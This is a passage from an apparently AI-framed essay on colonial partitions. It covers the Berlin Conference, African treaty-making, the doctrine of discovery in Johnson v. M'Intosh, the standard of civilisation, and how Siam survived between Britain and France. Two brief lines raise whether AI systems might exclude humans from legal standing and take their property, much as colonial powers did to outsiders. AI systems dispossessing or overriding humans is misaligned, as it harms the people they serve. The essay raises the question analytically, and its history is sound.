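The only frontiers to come out of Berlin were those of Leopold's future state, although many people believe that the delegates divided Africa by drawing lines across a map. Some of these frontiers came from side agreements that the Association signed with France and Portugal in February 1885. Later governments redrew most of the state's frontiers. The Association became the Congo Free State that summer, with Leopold as its sovereign.

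In *Endogenous Colonial Borders* (2024), Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet worked out when officials first drew and last substantially revised each of the 107 borders on the colonial map of about 1960. In the table, "interior" means land more than 300 kilometres from the sea.

| Year | Interior claimed by Europeans | Borders drawn in some form | Borders in final form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1887 | 22% | 31% | 7% |
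| 1895 | 58% | 55% | 25% |
| 1902 | 90% | 70% | 36% |

Even the 22 per cent for 1887 falls to 14 per cent without the Congo Free State. The median border first appeared in 1891 and took its final form in 1908.

The conference did speed up the race for land. Germany declared protectorates over Togoland and Cameroon in July 1884, while Bismarck and Ferry were still writing to each other about the agenda. British and German agents signed treaties with rulers in what became Nigeria and Tanzania while the delegates talked. Craven argues that the free-trade rules also encouraged colonial rule, although their stated purpose was to make it unnecessary. Merchants feared that a rival government would shut them out of a territory, and the surest way to prevent this was for their own government to claim it first.

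### Treaties with African rulers as evidence against rivals

Europeans acquired most African territory on paper before they controlled it. *The Acquisition of Africa (1870–1914)* (van der Linden, 2017) shows that they did this mainly through treaties in which African rulers ceded land or accepted a European protectorate. British agents signed about one such treaty a year between 1808 and 1883, and an average of 59 a year over the next decade.

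These treaties were useful mainly against other Europeans. The powers needed a way to settle competing claims without fighting, and they came to accept a ruler's mark on a treaty as proof. They also accepted a principle of suzerainty, under which a treaty with a ruler gave the European signatory a claim to all the land that ruler governed, including his vassals' lands. A claim could be recognised with little occupation. France signed a treaty in 1881 in Futa Jalon, a state in what is now Guinea, and Portugal later recognised the French protectorate in a border agreement. France did not defeat Futa Jalon militarily until 1896.

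The African rulers often had good reason to be unsure what they had agreed to. In a standard British treaty of 1884, a ruler received Queen Victoria's "gracious favour and protection", promised not to deal with other foreign powers, and let British consuls judge cases involving British subjects. The text did not mention giving up sovereignty. Percy Anderson, a senior Foreign Office official, wrote a memorandum that year asking how Britain should interpret such treaties. He noted that the Germans interpreted their own very similar treaties as creating exclusive German protectorates. If British officials were unsure what the documents meant, it is hard to see how the rulers who signed them could have given informed consent.

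Many rulers also had no authority to give away the land Europeans wanted. Van der Linden cites a British chief justice's 1898 report on West African land, which described the ruler as something like a trustee. Families held the land from the community, and he could not dispose of it without consulting the elders. European governments nevertheless found it convenient to treat such rulers as sovereigns who could sign the land away.

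### The Anglo-German agreement of 1890

European governments turned these claims into borders through treaties with one another. One example is the agreement that Britain and Germany signed on 1 July 1890. The sultan of Zanzibar was one of the main losers from it.

Carl Peters, a German adventurer, spent the last weeks of 1884 collecting treaties from chiefs in the interior behind Zanzibar's ports. The German government took the territory he claimed under its protection on 27 February 1885, the day after the conference closed. Sultan Barghash protested that the land was his, and German warships anchored off his capital that August. In 1886 Britain, his longtime patron, agreed with Germany to leave him his islands and a coastal strip ten miles deep. The two powers divided the land behind the strip into a British sphere of influence in the north and a German one in the south.

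The 1886 line stopped at the eastern shore of Lake Victoria, so the kingdom of Buganda, on the far side, remained open to claims by both powers. Its king, Mwanga, signed a treaty with Peters early in 1890. A few months later the two governments extended the line across the lake to the edge of the Congo Free State. This put Buganda in the British sphere and made Mwanga's treaty worthless.

Britain and Germany made other exchanges in the same document. Germany accepted a British protectorate over Zanzibar, and Britain promised to press the sultan to give up the southern part of his mainland coast, for which Germany then paid four million marks. Germany abandoned Witu, a small sultanate further north whose ruler had accepted German protection five years earlier. In the south-west, Germany gained the Caprivi Strip, a corridor to the Zambezi that is now part of Namibia. Britain handed over Heligoland,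 a North Sea island that mattered to German naval planners. The governments did not ask the islanders, about 2,000 Europeans, for their consent either.

Britain and Germany each promised not to acquire land, make treaties or accept protectorates inside the other's sphere. This was probably the most damaging clause for African rulers, because a king who disliked British terms could no longer seek better ones from Germany. The promise also made war between the two powers less likely, because their agents had less reason to compete for treaties with the same rulers.

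France also had to be brought into the bargain, because it and Britain had promised each other in 1862 to respect Zanzibar's independence. The French government objected to the new protectorate, but withdrew its objection in August 1890 in return for British recognition of a French protectorate over Madagascar and a French sphere south of Algeria and Tunisia, which France already held. The people of Madagascar had little to do with the dispute over Zanzibar, just as the Poles had little to do with the one over the Danube.

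As in Poland, compensation went to powers that could cause trouble. Portugal could cause little, so in January 1890 Britain simply gave it an ultimatum to stop military operations around Lake Malawi, and Portugal backed down. Britain and France came much closer to war in 1898, first over Bussa on the Niger and then over Fashoda on the Nile, but they settled both disputes by treaty.

### How far Africans influenced the borders

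Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister who negotiated the 1890 agreements, joked that Europeans had been giving each other mountains, rivers and lakes without knowing exactly where they were. This was true of many of the early boundary lines, but the powers revised them as they learned more, largely from Africans.

Paine and colleagues tested whether the final borders follow features that existed before colonial rule. They mapped 46 African states as they stood just before colonisation, divided the continent into 10,341 square cells, each about 55 kilometres across, and checked which cells contained a border in 1960. With other factors held constant, the frontier of an older African state raised the probability of a border in a cell from 14.2 to 23.8 per cent. Being entirely inside such a state lowered it from 16.0 to 6.6 per cent. Large rivers and lakes raised the probability even more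 than frontiers did. One of Africa's ten largest lakes raised it from 14.4 to 50.0 per cent.

Paine and colleagues also read treaties, colonial papers and diplomatic histories for all 107 borders, because a correlation can't show what the negotiators intended. They counted an older political frontier as having a direct effect only if they found evidence that Europeans had deliberately placed the border there. By this test, older frontiers directly affected 66 borders, or 62 per cent.

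This figure includes 47 borders, or 44 per cent of the total, that the 46 African states on the map shaped. It also includes 19 that followed other frontiers, such as those of white settlements in southern Africa, Ottoman territories in the north, Liberia, or the grazing lands of nomadic groups. The study acknowledges that coding the borders involves judgement.

Still, the evidence is strong enough to conclude that most borders were not arbitrary. Straight lines are the main feature of 37 per cent of them, well below the 80 per cent economists have sometimes quoted. Most of the straight borders lie in deserts, where the powers cared less about the line's exact position.

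The border between Nigeria and Niger shows how the process worked. A British company signed a treaty with the caliph of Sokoto in 1885. In 1890 France accepted that Britain should have whatever "fairly belongs to the Kingdom of Sokoto", and the two governments drew a straight line from the Niger River to Lake Chad. French officials later learned that some towns south of the line, including Maradi and Zinder, had never belonged to Sokoto. Maradi's rulers had fled there from Sokoto's armies and had fought them for decades. France wanted a habitable route between its colonies, so it used this history to have the line moved in 1904, which put Maradi under French rule.

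Some African rulers influenced the borders more directly. The sultan of Darfur kept his army and fought the French over his western frontier. Britain and France could not settle the border between Sudan and Chad until 1919, after Britain had deposed him. In 1922 a proposed British–Belgian border cut the region of Gisaka out of the kingdom of Rwanda. Rwanda's king, Musinga, allied himself with the Belgians and the Catholic Church to get it back, and succeeded because Belgium also stood to gain from the change.

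The research shows that Africans influenced where the borders went, but not that they could choose whether to live under European rule. The main exception was Ethiopia, which defeated an Italian army in 1896 and then negotiated its own frontiers. Keeping a kingdom intact also suited Europeans, because they could secure all of it with one treaty and govern it with its ruler's help. Unlike Poland, most of Africa's larger states were not split between powers, but they still lost their independence.

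### What the promises to the inhabitants were worth

The General Act combined rules for keeping the peace among the powers with promises to protect the people of the Congo basin. The Congo Free State, which covered most of the basin, broke those promises on an enormous scale.

Leopold's government first declared all "vacant" land state property. It counted as vacant almost everything beyond villages and their fields, including the forests where people hunted and gathered. In the early 1890s it reserved the rubber and ivory from most of this land for itself and a few favoured companies. Villagers had to deliver quotas of wild rubber as a tax. Soldiers enforced the quotas by taking hostages, burning villages and killing people, and sometimes cut off hands to prove to their officers that they had not wasted cartridges. Nobody had taken a census, so estimates of the population loss range from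 around a million to ten million or more.

This system violated Article 6, and most foreign merchants thought it also looked like the kind of monopoly that Article 5 prohibited. Leopold's defenders replied that a state collecting the produce of its own land was not trading. Snow explains that any of the other signatories was free to try to enforce the Act, but none had bound itself to do so.

The pressure came mostly from people outside government. E. D. Morel, a clerk at a Liverpool shipping line, noticed that ships from the Congo arrived full of rubber and ivory but returned carrying little except guns, ammunition and supplies for officials. He concluded that no one was paying the Congolese for what they produced. Missionaries supplied eyewitness accounts and photographs, and merchants complained about lost trade. In 1903 the House of Commons called on the British government to consult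 the other signatories of the General Act, but they gave little response. Roger Casement, a British consul, then travelled up the river and reported in detail on the killings and mutilations. Morel founded the Congo Reform Association in 1904, with Casement's support. Leopold appointed his own commission, which largely confirmed the charges in 1905.

Belgium took the Congo from King Leopold II in November 1908 and gave him fifty million francs, which it described as gratitude for his sacrifices. The Congolese did not become independent until 1960.

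The General Act helped bring about this result by giving Britain a legal reason to complain about how another government treated its own subjects. The Foreign Office compiled a 265-page brief accusing Leopold of violating the Act's spirit. But the Act's promises did nothing to prevent the abuses, and more than twenty years passed before Leopold lost control. His monopolies also harmed European traders, which probably contributed to his loss of control. The Act protected those traders' interests in much more detail than those of the Congolese.

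The powers made broader promises in the Brussels Act of 2 July 1890, which aimed to suppress the slave trade throughout Africa. Zanzibar had been excluded from the Berlin Conference but was allowed to sign this act. It signed the day after Britain and Germany agreed to end its independence.

In the Brussels Act, the signatories also agreed to ban imports of modern rifles and ammunition into most of Africa south of the Sahara, with exceptions for colonial forces and licensed Europeans. Africans could buy only old-fashioned muskets and common gunpowder, under supervision. The ban was justified as protecting Africans from slavery, and slave raiders did depend on guns. But it also kept modern weapons from rulers who wanted to resist European armies, in the same decade that those armies were moving inland to take control of land their governments had claimed on paper. The ban was far from complete,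 because smuggling continued and some governments sold arms to their rivals' opponents.

An attached declaration allowed import duties in the Congo basin, which the General Act had ruled out for twenty years. Leopold had argued that he needed the money to fight slavery.

### Long-run effects on divided peoples

Colonial borders that kept large kingdoms whole often divided peoples who had no central government. Britain kept the main Yoruba states together in Nigeria because it had treaties with their rulers. Further west, where Yoruba communities were politically divided, France could make credible claims, and part of the Yoruba homeland ended up in what is now Benin.

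In *The Long-Run Effects of the Scramble for Africa* (2016), the economists Stelios Michalopoulos and Elias Papaioannou used the anthropologist George Murdock's map of ethnic homelands to compare groups split by national borders with groups that were not split. Political violence was more frequent, deadlier and longer-lasting in the split homelands. Neighbouring countries intervened there militarily more often, and surveys showed that people from split groups were poorer. The two sets of groups had looked similar before colonisation, apart from land area and the presence of lakes and rivers, so the economists attribute the later differences to the borders.

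Paine and colleagues question part of this reasoning, though not the finding that many groups were split. They argue that the Murdock map is a poor guide to whether older states influenced the borders, because it shows ethnic groups, not states. On their own map, Europeans systematically avoided cutting through states and were freer to cut through decentralised societies. If decentralised societies would have had different histories anyway, that difference, rather than the border, may explain some of the gap between split and unsplit groups. Their study doesn't show how large this bias is, or that it explains the violence.

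They also think that research on split groups has drawn attention away from another harm, which earlier scholars called suffocation. This means forcing peoples with no shared political history into one large country. Drawing the borders more carefully would not have solved this problem. Most of Africa's old states were too small to become colonies of the size Europeans wanted, and any fixed borders would have divided some of the peoples who had no clear frontiers. Comparing split and unsplit groups cannot measure this harm, or the wider harm of conquest, because nearly all the groups of both kinds came under colonial rule.

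## How did the dividing powers justify leaving the inhabitants out?

Spain, Britain and Russia all took territory from people who had done them no harm, yet other governments kept signing agreements about land with them. Part of the explanation is that the powers recognised the claims of only a limited group. In the fifteenth century this group was Christian princes, and in the nineteenth it was "civilised" states. Taking land from someone outside the group broke no promise to anyone inside it, so Portugal could learn little from Spain's treatment of Caribbean islanders about whether Spain would respect a border with Portugal. This historical exclusion is well documented, but whether AIs would exclude humans in the same way is a separate question.

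### A line through the Atlantic

In 1455 Pope Nicholas V issued a decree authorising the king of Portugal to "subdue all Saracens and pagans whatsoever", take their possessions and enslave them (quoted in MNHS, *The Doctrine of Discovery*). After Columbus's first voyage, Pope Alexander VI gave Castile the newly discovered lands beyond a line 100 leagues west and south of the Azores and Cape Verde Islands, except those a Christian prince already held. Portugal protested, for reasons that historians still dispute according to the encyclopedia entry *Tordesillas, Treaty of (1494)*, and the two crowns then negotiated directly.

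Spain and Portugal agreed on a line from pole to pole, 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Everything east of it would belong to Portugal and everything west to Spain, including lands no European had yet seen. They did this "for the sake of peace and concord", according to *The treaty of Tordesillas June 7 1494*. Much of the text deals with violations. Neither crown could send ships to the other's side to explore, trade or conquer. If a captain found land there anyway, his king had to surrender it immediately, so there was little reason to search for it. Both crowns asked the pope to confirm the treaty and to impose church penalties on anyone who violated it.

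The treaty worked fairly well between Spain and Portugal, although sailors could not measure longitude accurately. In the 1520s both claimed the Moluccas, the spice islands of what is now Indonesia, because nobody had said where the line ran on the far side of the world. Spain sold its claim to Portugal in 1529 for 350,000 ducats. Other Christian kings had never agreed to the treaty. Francis I of France reportedly asked to see the clause in Adam's will that left him out. France and England sent their own ships across the Atlantic, so the powers needed a rule that more of them would accept.

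### What Johnson v. M'Intosh left to the inhabitants

The dividing powers came to share the doctrine of discovery. It gave the European government whose subjects first reached a land the right to acquire that land from its inhabitants, and barred other Europeans from doing so. The US Supreme Court gave the most influential statement of the doctrine in 1823.

Chiefs of the Illinois and Piankeshaw nations sold land north-west of the Ohio River to private buyers in 1773 and 1775. The nations later ceded the same land to the United States, which sold part of it to William M'Intosh. People who claimed the land through the earlier sales sued him. The court accepted that the nations had rightfully possessed the land and that the chiefs had whatever authority their people could give them. It had to decide only whether American courts could recognise a title that came from the nations, and it ruled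 unanimously that they could not.

Chief Justice Marshall, in *Johnson & Graham v. M'Intosh*, began with the Europeans' relations with one another. They all wanted the same continent, so they needed a common principle "in order to avoid conflicting settlements, and consequent war with each other". Under this principle, discovery gave a government title against all other European governments, and the government completed that title by taking possession. Since the other Europeans had to stay out, only the discoverer could acquire land from the inhabitants. The discoverer's treatment of the inhabitants was a matter between the two, and no other power could intervene.

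Marshall called the inhabitants the rightful occupants, with a "legal as well as just claim" to keep their land and use it as they wished. But they could sell it only to the discovering government or with its approval, and they no longer had complete sovereignty. The discoverer could end their right of occupancy by purchase or conquest, and it could grant the land to its own colonists, subject to that right, while the inhabitants still lived there. Marshall noted that almost every land title in the colonies depended on such grants.

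The limit on sales took away most of the inhabitants' bargaining power. Suppose a nation would sell a valley for as little as 10, Britain would pay up to 100, and France up to 80. If both can bid, the price will be at least 80, but if France must stay out, Britain can offer 11. The inhabitants also lost the chance to play one power against the other. African rulers later lost the same chance when Britain and Germany promised to stay out of each other's spheres.

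Marshall wrote that in 1763 Britain gave up its claims west of the Mississippi, where it did not possess "a foot of land". He argued that Britain had still surrendered something, because France could now treat any British attempt to buy land there from Native people as an invasion. France ceded Louisiana to Spain in a secret treaty at about the same time, later got it back, and sold it to the United States in 1803. Native nations occupied most of it throughout, and Marshall described them as "in fact independent".

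The same history suggests that the rule was not very good at preventing war. England and the Netherlands settled their dispute over New York by force, and Britain and France fought what Marshall called a long and bloody war over the Ohio country. Marshall argued that these powers disagreed about who held title under the rule, not about the rule itself. He may have been right, but their agreement on the rule did not spare people from the fighting.

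Marshall called the idea of turning discovery into conquest "extravagant" and allowed that the restriction on sales might conflict with natural right. But he reasoned that no court could question the principle, because a country had grown up under it and most people's property depended on it. This argument defends settlers who had relied on the rule, but not the governments that first adopted it.

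Marshall also had to explain why the usual law of conquest did not apply. Conquered people normally became subjects of the conqueror and kept their property. He wrote that this was impossible with Native Americans, because they were "fierce savages" who lived mainly from the forest and would fight any attempt to govern them. The description was wrong about many nations, including the Illinois, who farmed maize. Under his reasoning, people who defended their independence also had weaker property rights than people who gave in. Yet elsewhere in the opinion, he treated their strength as the reason Britain reserved the land beyond the Appalachians for them in 1763, writing that they were too powerful and brave "not to be dreaded as formidable enemies".

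### Britain's allies in 1783

People outside the group might hope that a powerful ally inside it would protect them. In the American War of Independence, most of the Mohawk, Seneca, Cayuga and Onondaga fought for Britain, as did many Shawnee, Delaware, Cherokee and Creek. In the 1783 Treaty of Paris, Britain ceded to the United States all the land between the Appalachians and the Mississippi, from the Great Lakes to Florida. No Native nation took part in the negotiations, and the treaty doesn't mention any of them.

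The British commander at Fort Niagara reported that leaders of the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, could not believe the news. They considered themselves the king's allies, not his subjects, and said he had no right to give away land that was not his. But Marshall reasoned that Britain had held the exclusive right to buy or conquer the land and had transferred that right to the Americans. He does not mention that some of the people living there had just fought on Britain's side.

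Britain still gave its allies some support. In 1784 it gave the Mohawk and others a large tract on the Grand River, in what is now Ontario, and it kept troops in several forts on the American side of the border until 1796. But it would not fight for them. When an American army defeated a confederacy of north-western nations at Fallen Timbers in 1794, the commander of a nearby British fort closed the gates on the retreating warriors.

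Siding with the winner did not help much either. The Oneida fought for the Americans, who guaranteed their land in 1784, but by 1788 New York State had obtained most of it. As with Prussia's alliance with Poland in 1790, the stronger partner valued the weaker one only while a particular quarrel lasted.

### The standard of civilisation

By the nineteenth century, being Christian was no longer the main test of legal standing. Earlier jurists had mostly believed in a natural law that bound all peoples, at least in principle. Their successors favoured positivism, the view that only a state's own consent can bind it, so they had to decide which societies were states. In *The Evolution of International Law*, Anghie (2006) describes how European jurists used openly racial and cultural criteria for this. Societies that did not meet these criteria had no legal standing to object when a European state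 took their land.

In 1894 John Westlake, professor of international law at Cambridge, gave a version of the test that historians call the standard of civilisation. He asked whether the local people could provide a government under which Europeans could live much as they did at home. He thought the large Asian empires could, if Europeans there answered to their own consuls instead of local courts. Their treaties therefore counted, and their territory was legally theirs. Siam, now Thailand, was partly recognised in this way. It was never a colony, but it had to sign unequal treaties that put foreigners outside its law. Westlake thought most African and Native American societies failed the test altogether and needed a European government, because Europeans would come regardless.

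This measured how useful a government was to newcomers, so a society could run its own affairs perfectly well and still fail.

Westlake said openly that the law should only settle rival claims among civilised states, leaving the treatment of the inhabitants to the conscience of whichever state won. He argued that if the inhabitants' interests could support a legal claim, governments would have one more excuse for war, and the war would devastate the inhabitants' own country. Marshall had made the same argument about peace seventy years earlier. The concern was reasonable, because colonial wars between Europeans did harm local people badly, but Westlake took it for granted that some European state would have the land.

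Westlake's treatment of private property shows most clearly who had legal standing in his view. Suppose an African community sold a plot to a German before any European state ruled the area, and Britain later took over the area. Britain owed Germany a legal duty to respect the purchase. If the buyer was British, Britain had only a moral duty. The sellers had no rights in international law. Westlake also denied that such people could transfer sovereignty by treaty, since they could not grant what they did not understand. Governments generally ignored him, because treaties with African rulers were useful against rivals. Anghie points out the paradox that these people were denied legal status but treated as having enough of it to sign away their rights.

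A society could rise in standing, as Japan did. It rewrote its laws on European models, and in 1899 foreigners there came under Japanese courts. It also defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, so it's hard to say whether legal reform or military strength did more to raise its standing. Once it had joined the great powers, Japan acted as they did and annexed Korea in 1910, after the United States, Britain and Russia had accepted its control there. *A Conceptual History of Recognition*, a study of British legal writing, concludes more generally that recognition served to rank political communities and made it easier to exploit those at the bottom.

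### Four later deals

Later powers kept making such agreements, including about states whose existence they fully recognised.

| Deal | Parties | What they divided | Who was absent | Secret? | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty of San Lorenzo (1795) | Spain and the United States | Disputed land north of Florida | Creek, Choctaw, Chickasaw and Cherokee | No | About 15 years, until the US began annexing Spanish West Florida |
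| Anglo-Russian Convention (1907) | Britain and Russia | Spheres of influence in Persia | The Persian government | No | About 10 years, until Russia's revolutionary government renounced it |
| Sykes–Picot agreement (1916) | Britain and France, with Russia's assent | Ottoman lands, mainly the Arab provinces | The Ottoman government and Arab leaders | Yes, until November 1917 | About 4 years, until Britain and France replaced it with a revised division |
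| Molotov–Ribbentrop protocol (1939) | Germany and the Soviet Union | Poland, Finland, the Baltic states and Romanian Bessarabia | All of their governments | Yes; Moscow denied it until 1989 | 22 months, until Germany invaded the Soviet Union |

As Marshall observed, Spain and the United States both claimed the land they divided in their 1795 treaty, but Native people occupied most of it. Spain had been supporting the Creek and their neighbours as a barrier against American settlers. Under the treaty, each side promised not to ally with nations living in the other's territory, so the southern nations lost Spain as a counterweight to the United States.

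The parties kept a deal secret when someone could still spoil it. Britain and Russia published the Persian convention, which began by promising to respect Persia's integrity and independence, because Persia could do little about it. In 1916, however, Britain and France kept their agreement secret because Britain needed Sharif Hussein of Mecca to lead an Arab revolt against the Ottomans. Britain had encouraged him to expect an independent Arab state, in terms that were hard to reconcile with its promises to France. The Bolsheviks later found the agreement in the Russian archives and published it. The secrecy of the 1939 deal stopped the intended victims from preparing together.

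Three of the four deals ended mainly because one party changed or the parties quarrelled. Sykes–Picot is a partial exception, since Turkish armies overturned its plans for Anatolia. The inhabitants seldom gained control when a deal ended. In 1920 Britain and France divided the Arab provinces again, this time as "mandates" under the League of Nations, which made the two powers trustees for peoples it considered unready to govern themselves. Anghie quotes Arthur Hirtzel, a British official who wanted Iraq to have Arab institutions that Britain could safely leave "while pulling the strings ourselves".

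### Objections from inside

Some Europeans objected to these rules from the start. In 1511 Antonio de Montesinos, a Dominican friar on Hispaniola, preached against the settlers' cruelty to its inhabitants. *History of Doctrine of Discovery is complicated* (Longhurst, 2026) reports that Graydon Nicholas, a retired judge, Catholic and elder of the Wolastoqey First Nation in Canada, considers the history of the church's role incomplete without people like Montesinos.

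In 1537 Pope Paul III went further, declaring in the bull *Sublimis Deus* that Native Americans, and any other people Christians might later discover, should keep their liberty and property even if they were not Christian. The following year, under pressure from Emperor Charles V, who was also king of Spain, Paul withdrew a companion document that threatened violators with excommunication, though the principle remained.

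Francisco de Vitoria, a Dominican theologian at Salamanca, was an early and careful critic who lectured on Spain's claims in 1539. He held that the pope could not give away lands he did not own. He also held that discovery gave Spain no title, because the lands already had owners. Discovering America gave Spain no more right to it than the Americans would have had to Spain if they had discovered it. He argued that the Americans were able to own and govern, citing their laws, magistrates, marriages, workshops and trade.

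Yet Vitoria gave Spain other grounds for conquest. He thought natural law let Spaniards travel and trade in the Americas as long as they did no harm, and that expelling them was an act of war. A people who tried to keep the Spanish out could therefore give them a lawful reason to fight, and even to take the country. Vitoria also considered whether the inhabitants were fit to run a proper state or needed Spain as a guardian. Anghie argues that he brought Native Americans under a universal law mainly to show how they broke it. This is somewhat harsh, because Vitoria put forward guardianship only tentatively and said it would have to serve their interests. But the right to travel was equal only in theory, since no American ships were sailing to Spain, and later empires relied heavily on the idea of guardianship.

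In 1776 the British philosopher Richard Price asked whether the Japanese could become the owners of Britain by sailing along its coast. Kasson suggested at Berlin that the powers should seek the inhabitants' consent. These critics often had good arguments and sometimes official positions, but they rarely had the support of a government that stood to gain from enforcing what they said.

### Where the doctrine stands now

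Indigenous groups spent decades asking the Catholic Church to renounce its fifteenth-century decrees. On 30 March 2023 the Vatican responded with the *Joint Statement of the Dicasteries for Culture and Education* (2023), which repudiates the doctrine of discovery but does not revoke the decrees. The statement says that the doctrine was never Catholic teaching and that competing colonial powers manipulated the decrees for political purposes. It also admits that the decrees failed to reflect the equal dignity and rights of indigenous peoples, and that church authorities sometimes did not oppose the abuses.

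The doctrine still forms the basis of some property law, as the Los Angeles Times' *Responding to Indigenous demands, Vatican repudiates the 'Doctrine of Discovery'* (2023) noted. A church statement cannot change that, because courts in the United States rely on Marshall's opinion, in which he wrote that even Spain had not based its title solely on the pope's grant.

Miller (2026), in *The International Law of Colonialism*, finds ten elements of the doctrine of discovery in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* and argues that the doctrine still applies and still harms indigenous nations. There is good evidence for this in American law, since the Supreme Court cited the doctrine in 2005 when it ruled against the Oneida in a dispute over New York land they had bought back.

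American courts have also stretched the doctrine of discovery beyond land. In 1832, Marshall's court described Native nations as independent political communities that had lost only the right to deal with European powers other than the first discoverer. In 1886 the court nevertheless cited discovery, among other grounds, to let Congress punish crimes between Native people on their own land. Dissenting in *Veneno v. United States*, Gorsuch (2025) argues that this was a mistake, because discovery settled claims among Europeans and took away none of a nation's right to govern itself. Only Justice Clarence Thomas joined the dissent, and the court declined to reconsider the 1886 decision.

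Canada has not settled whether indigenous title can prevail over privately owned land. In May 2026 its Supreme Court left the question open when it refused, without giving reasons, to hear an appeal in a case that the Wolastoqey First Nations had brought in New Brunswick (St.Pierre, 2026, *Supreme Court silence leaves questions lingering over Aboriginal title and private property*). Marshall had faced a similar difficulty two centuries earlier, when he declined to question a rule on which most settlers' property depended.

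### Why recognition did not save Poland

Poland had the standing that the Piankeshaw lacked. It had a Christian king, ambassadors and treaties with all its neighbours, and nobody in 1772 denied that it was a state. The three courts instead said that Poland's disorder endangered them and that they had old rights to particular provinces. They also made Poland's parliament ratify the loss. Recognition as a state therefore changed how Poland lost the land but didn't prevent the loss.

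A rule about outsiders therefore explains only some partitions. It helps explain how powers could take land in America and Africa without making each other fear for their own territory. Dividing a member of the group was more alarming, since any other member might be next. When Poland was divided, compensation reassured its strong neighbours, but weaker states still had to worry.

In the short run, recognition of a state depended on the same powers that wanted its land. On 17 September 1939 the Soviet government told the Polish ambassador in Moscow that the Polish state had ceased to exist, so its treaties with Poland, including a non-aggression pact, no longer applied. Soviet troops crossed the border that morning, while Poland's government was still in the country. But recognition could still matter later. The United States refused to accept the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and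 Lithuania in 1940, and in 1991 the three countries resumed their independence as existing states instead of having to establish themselves as new ones.

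## Would the weaker peoples have kept their land if the strong had not agreed?

If the talks over Poland and Africa had failed, the inhabitants might have kept their land. Some power might also have taken it anyway, in which case the agreements only made the conquest easier and more orderly.

History can't be rerun, so the evidence has to come from comparisons. Ideally, one would compare weak states that lay between rivals and were about equally easy to conquer, but differed in whether those rivals had made a deal. If agreement mattered, the states whose neighbours had no deal should have survived more often. Timing is also evidence, because when a protector stops defending a weak state just as it settles with the attacker, the settlement is the likely reason.

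The effect of these deals is hard to judge, partly because powers tend to make them about states that already look weak. A deal may then be a sign of a coming collapse rather than its cause.

### Conquest by a single power

Britain took Tasmania without an agreement with anyone. It sent the first settlers in 1803, when several thousand Aboriginal people lived on the island. As sheep farms spread in the 1820s, colonists and Aboriginal people fought the Black War. The governor declared martial law in 1828, and two years later he sent a line of about 2,200 men across the settled districts to drive out those who remained. The line caught almost nobody, but the war had already killed most of the Aboriginal people. George Augustus Robinson, a builder working for the government, then persuaded the survivors to move to Flinders Island. About 200 went, and by 1847 only 47 were left. Today's Aboriginal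 Tasmanians descend largely from women who had lived with seal hunters.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi cites Tasmania as the most likely case of a total expropriation that profited the people who carried it out. Assadi thinks there was nobody to negotiate with, but Robinson did negotiate with the surviving bands. Rivalry with France did not protect the Tasmanians. A French expedition charted the coast in 1802, and officials in Sydney hurried to settle the island partly because they feared that France would claim it.

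The United States didn't need a foreign partner to remove the Cherokee either. In 1802 the federal government had promised Georgia to end Native title within the state, once it could do so peaceably and on reasonable terms. Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830, by 102 votes to 97 in the House. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed a treaty exchanging the nation's land for five million dollars and territory in what is now Oklahoma. The elected chief, John Ross, protested with a petition of more than 15,000 names, but the Senate approved the treaty by a one-vote margin. Soldiers rounded up most of the roughly 16,000 Cherokee in 1838, and perhaps 4,000 people died in the camps and on the journey.

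Earlier agreements help explain why no foreign power was around to object when the Cherokee lost their land. Spain had given up its alliances with the southern Native nations in 1795, and it ceded Florida to the United States in 1819. At the peace talks of 1814, Britain demanded a permanent Native territory south of Canada but later dropped it. Tasmania is clearer evidence that a people can lose everything without a deal among rival powers, because earlier deals had left the Cherokee with only one power within reach.

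Neither case shows what happens to a people that still has two strong and hostile neighbours.

### How Siam lasted between Britain and France

Siam had Britain to its west in Burma and France to its east in Vietnam and Cambodia. *The Anglo-French Declaration of January 1896 and the Independence of Siam* (Jeshurun, 1970) traces the two governments' dealings through their archives and finds that Britain and France settled Siam's future without consulting it.

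In late 1892 Siam asked Britain for a mild form of protectorate. It then offered never to cede land without British approval if Britain would defend the country. The Foreign Office refused both times, partly because it feared how France would react. France wanted the land east of the Mekong River, and British officials advised Siam to give it up "and save the rest". When French gunboats sailed to Bangkok in July 1893, Siam asked about naval support and Britain ruled it out.

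Britain did act over two provinces, Battambang and Siem Reap, because they lay close to Bangkok. The foreign secretary, Lord Rosebery, threatened war, and France left them alone. Soon afterwards he told the prime minister that a French Siam would put another great military power on Britain's eastern frontier, and that French tariffs would destroy a trade that Britain had almost to itself. Rivalry between Britain and France protected Siam in 1893, but only in the parts that mattered to Britain.

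Rosebery's successor, Lord Kimberley, wanted something safer than repeated threats. In 1894 he considered abandoning Siam to France and taking the Malay Peninsula in return, or setting up a British protectorate, which would have needed a large army. He preferred a joint guarantee with France. He needed something to trade for it, so in March 1895 he had 130 Gurkha soldiers occupy Mong Sing, a town on the French side of the upper Mekong.

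Siam tried to use the rivalry as well. In July 1894 Britain's representative in Bangkok reported rumours that Prince Svasti, a Siamese envoy, was seeking a French protectorate. Kimberley was alarmed enough to warn Paris, although the Foreign Office suspected that the Siamese were deliberately telling its representative frightening stories.

Kimberley meant to guarantee the whole kingdom, but his government fell in June 1895. Lord Salisbury then offered France a guarantee covering only the valley of the Menam, or Chao Phraya, the river on which Bangkok stands. This left Britain free to expand in the Malay Peninsula, and the French saw at once that it also left them free in the east.

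Britain and France signed the declaration on 15 January 1896. Each promised not to send armed forces into central Siam "in any case or under any pretext" without the other's consent. *Mr. Eustis to Mr. Olney*, a dispatch from the American ambassador in Paris, includes the text. Both governments also promised to seek no special privileges in the region and to make no agreement allowing a third power to do what they had renounced. Neither promised to defend Siam. Britain gave up Mong Sing, and the declaration also dealt with the lower Niger and trade with Tunis.

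In a published dispatch, *The Marquess of Salisbury to the Marquess of Dufferin and Ava*, Salisbury insisted that Britain fully recognised Siam's title to the rest of its territory. He wrote that he had singled out the Menam valley because it was the area that affected British commerce. Within weeks, Siam tested this recognition by advertising in English newspapers for Englishmen to serve as commissioners in its eastern provinces, near the French. The Foreign Office refused to allow it, and one official asked what Britain would say to a French commissioner in the Malay states.

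In 1904 Britain and France made their division of influence in Siam explicit. In the *Declaration concerning Siam, Madagascar, and the New Hebrides*, printed by the British foreign ministry (FCDO, 1905), each recognised that the other had influence on its own side of the Menam basin.

| Year | Taker | What Siam gave up | What it got |
|---|---|---|---|
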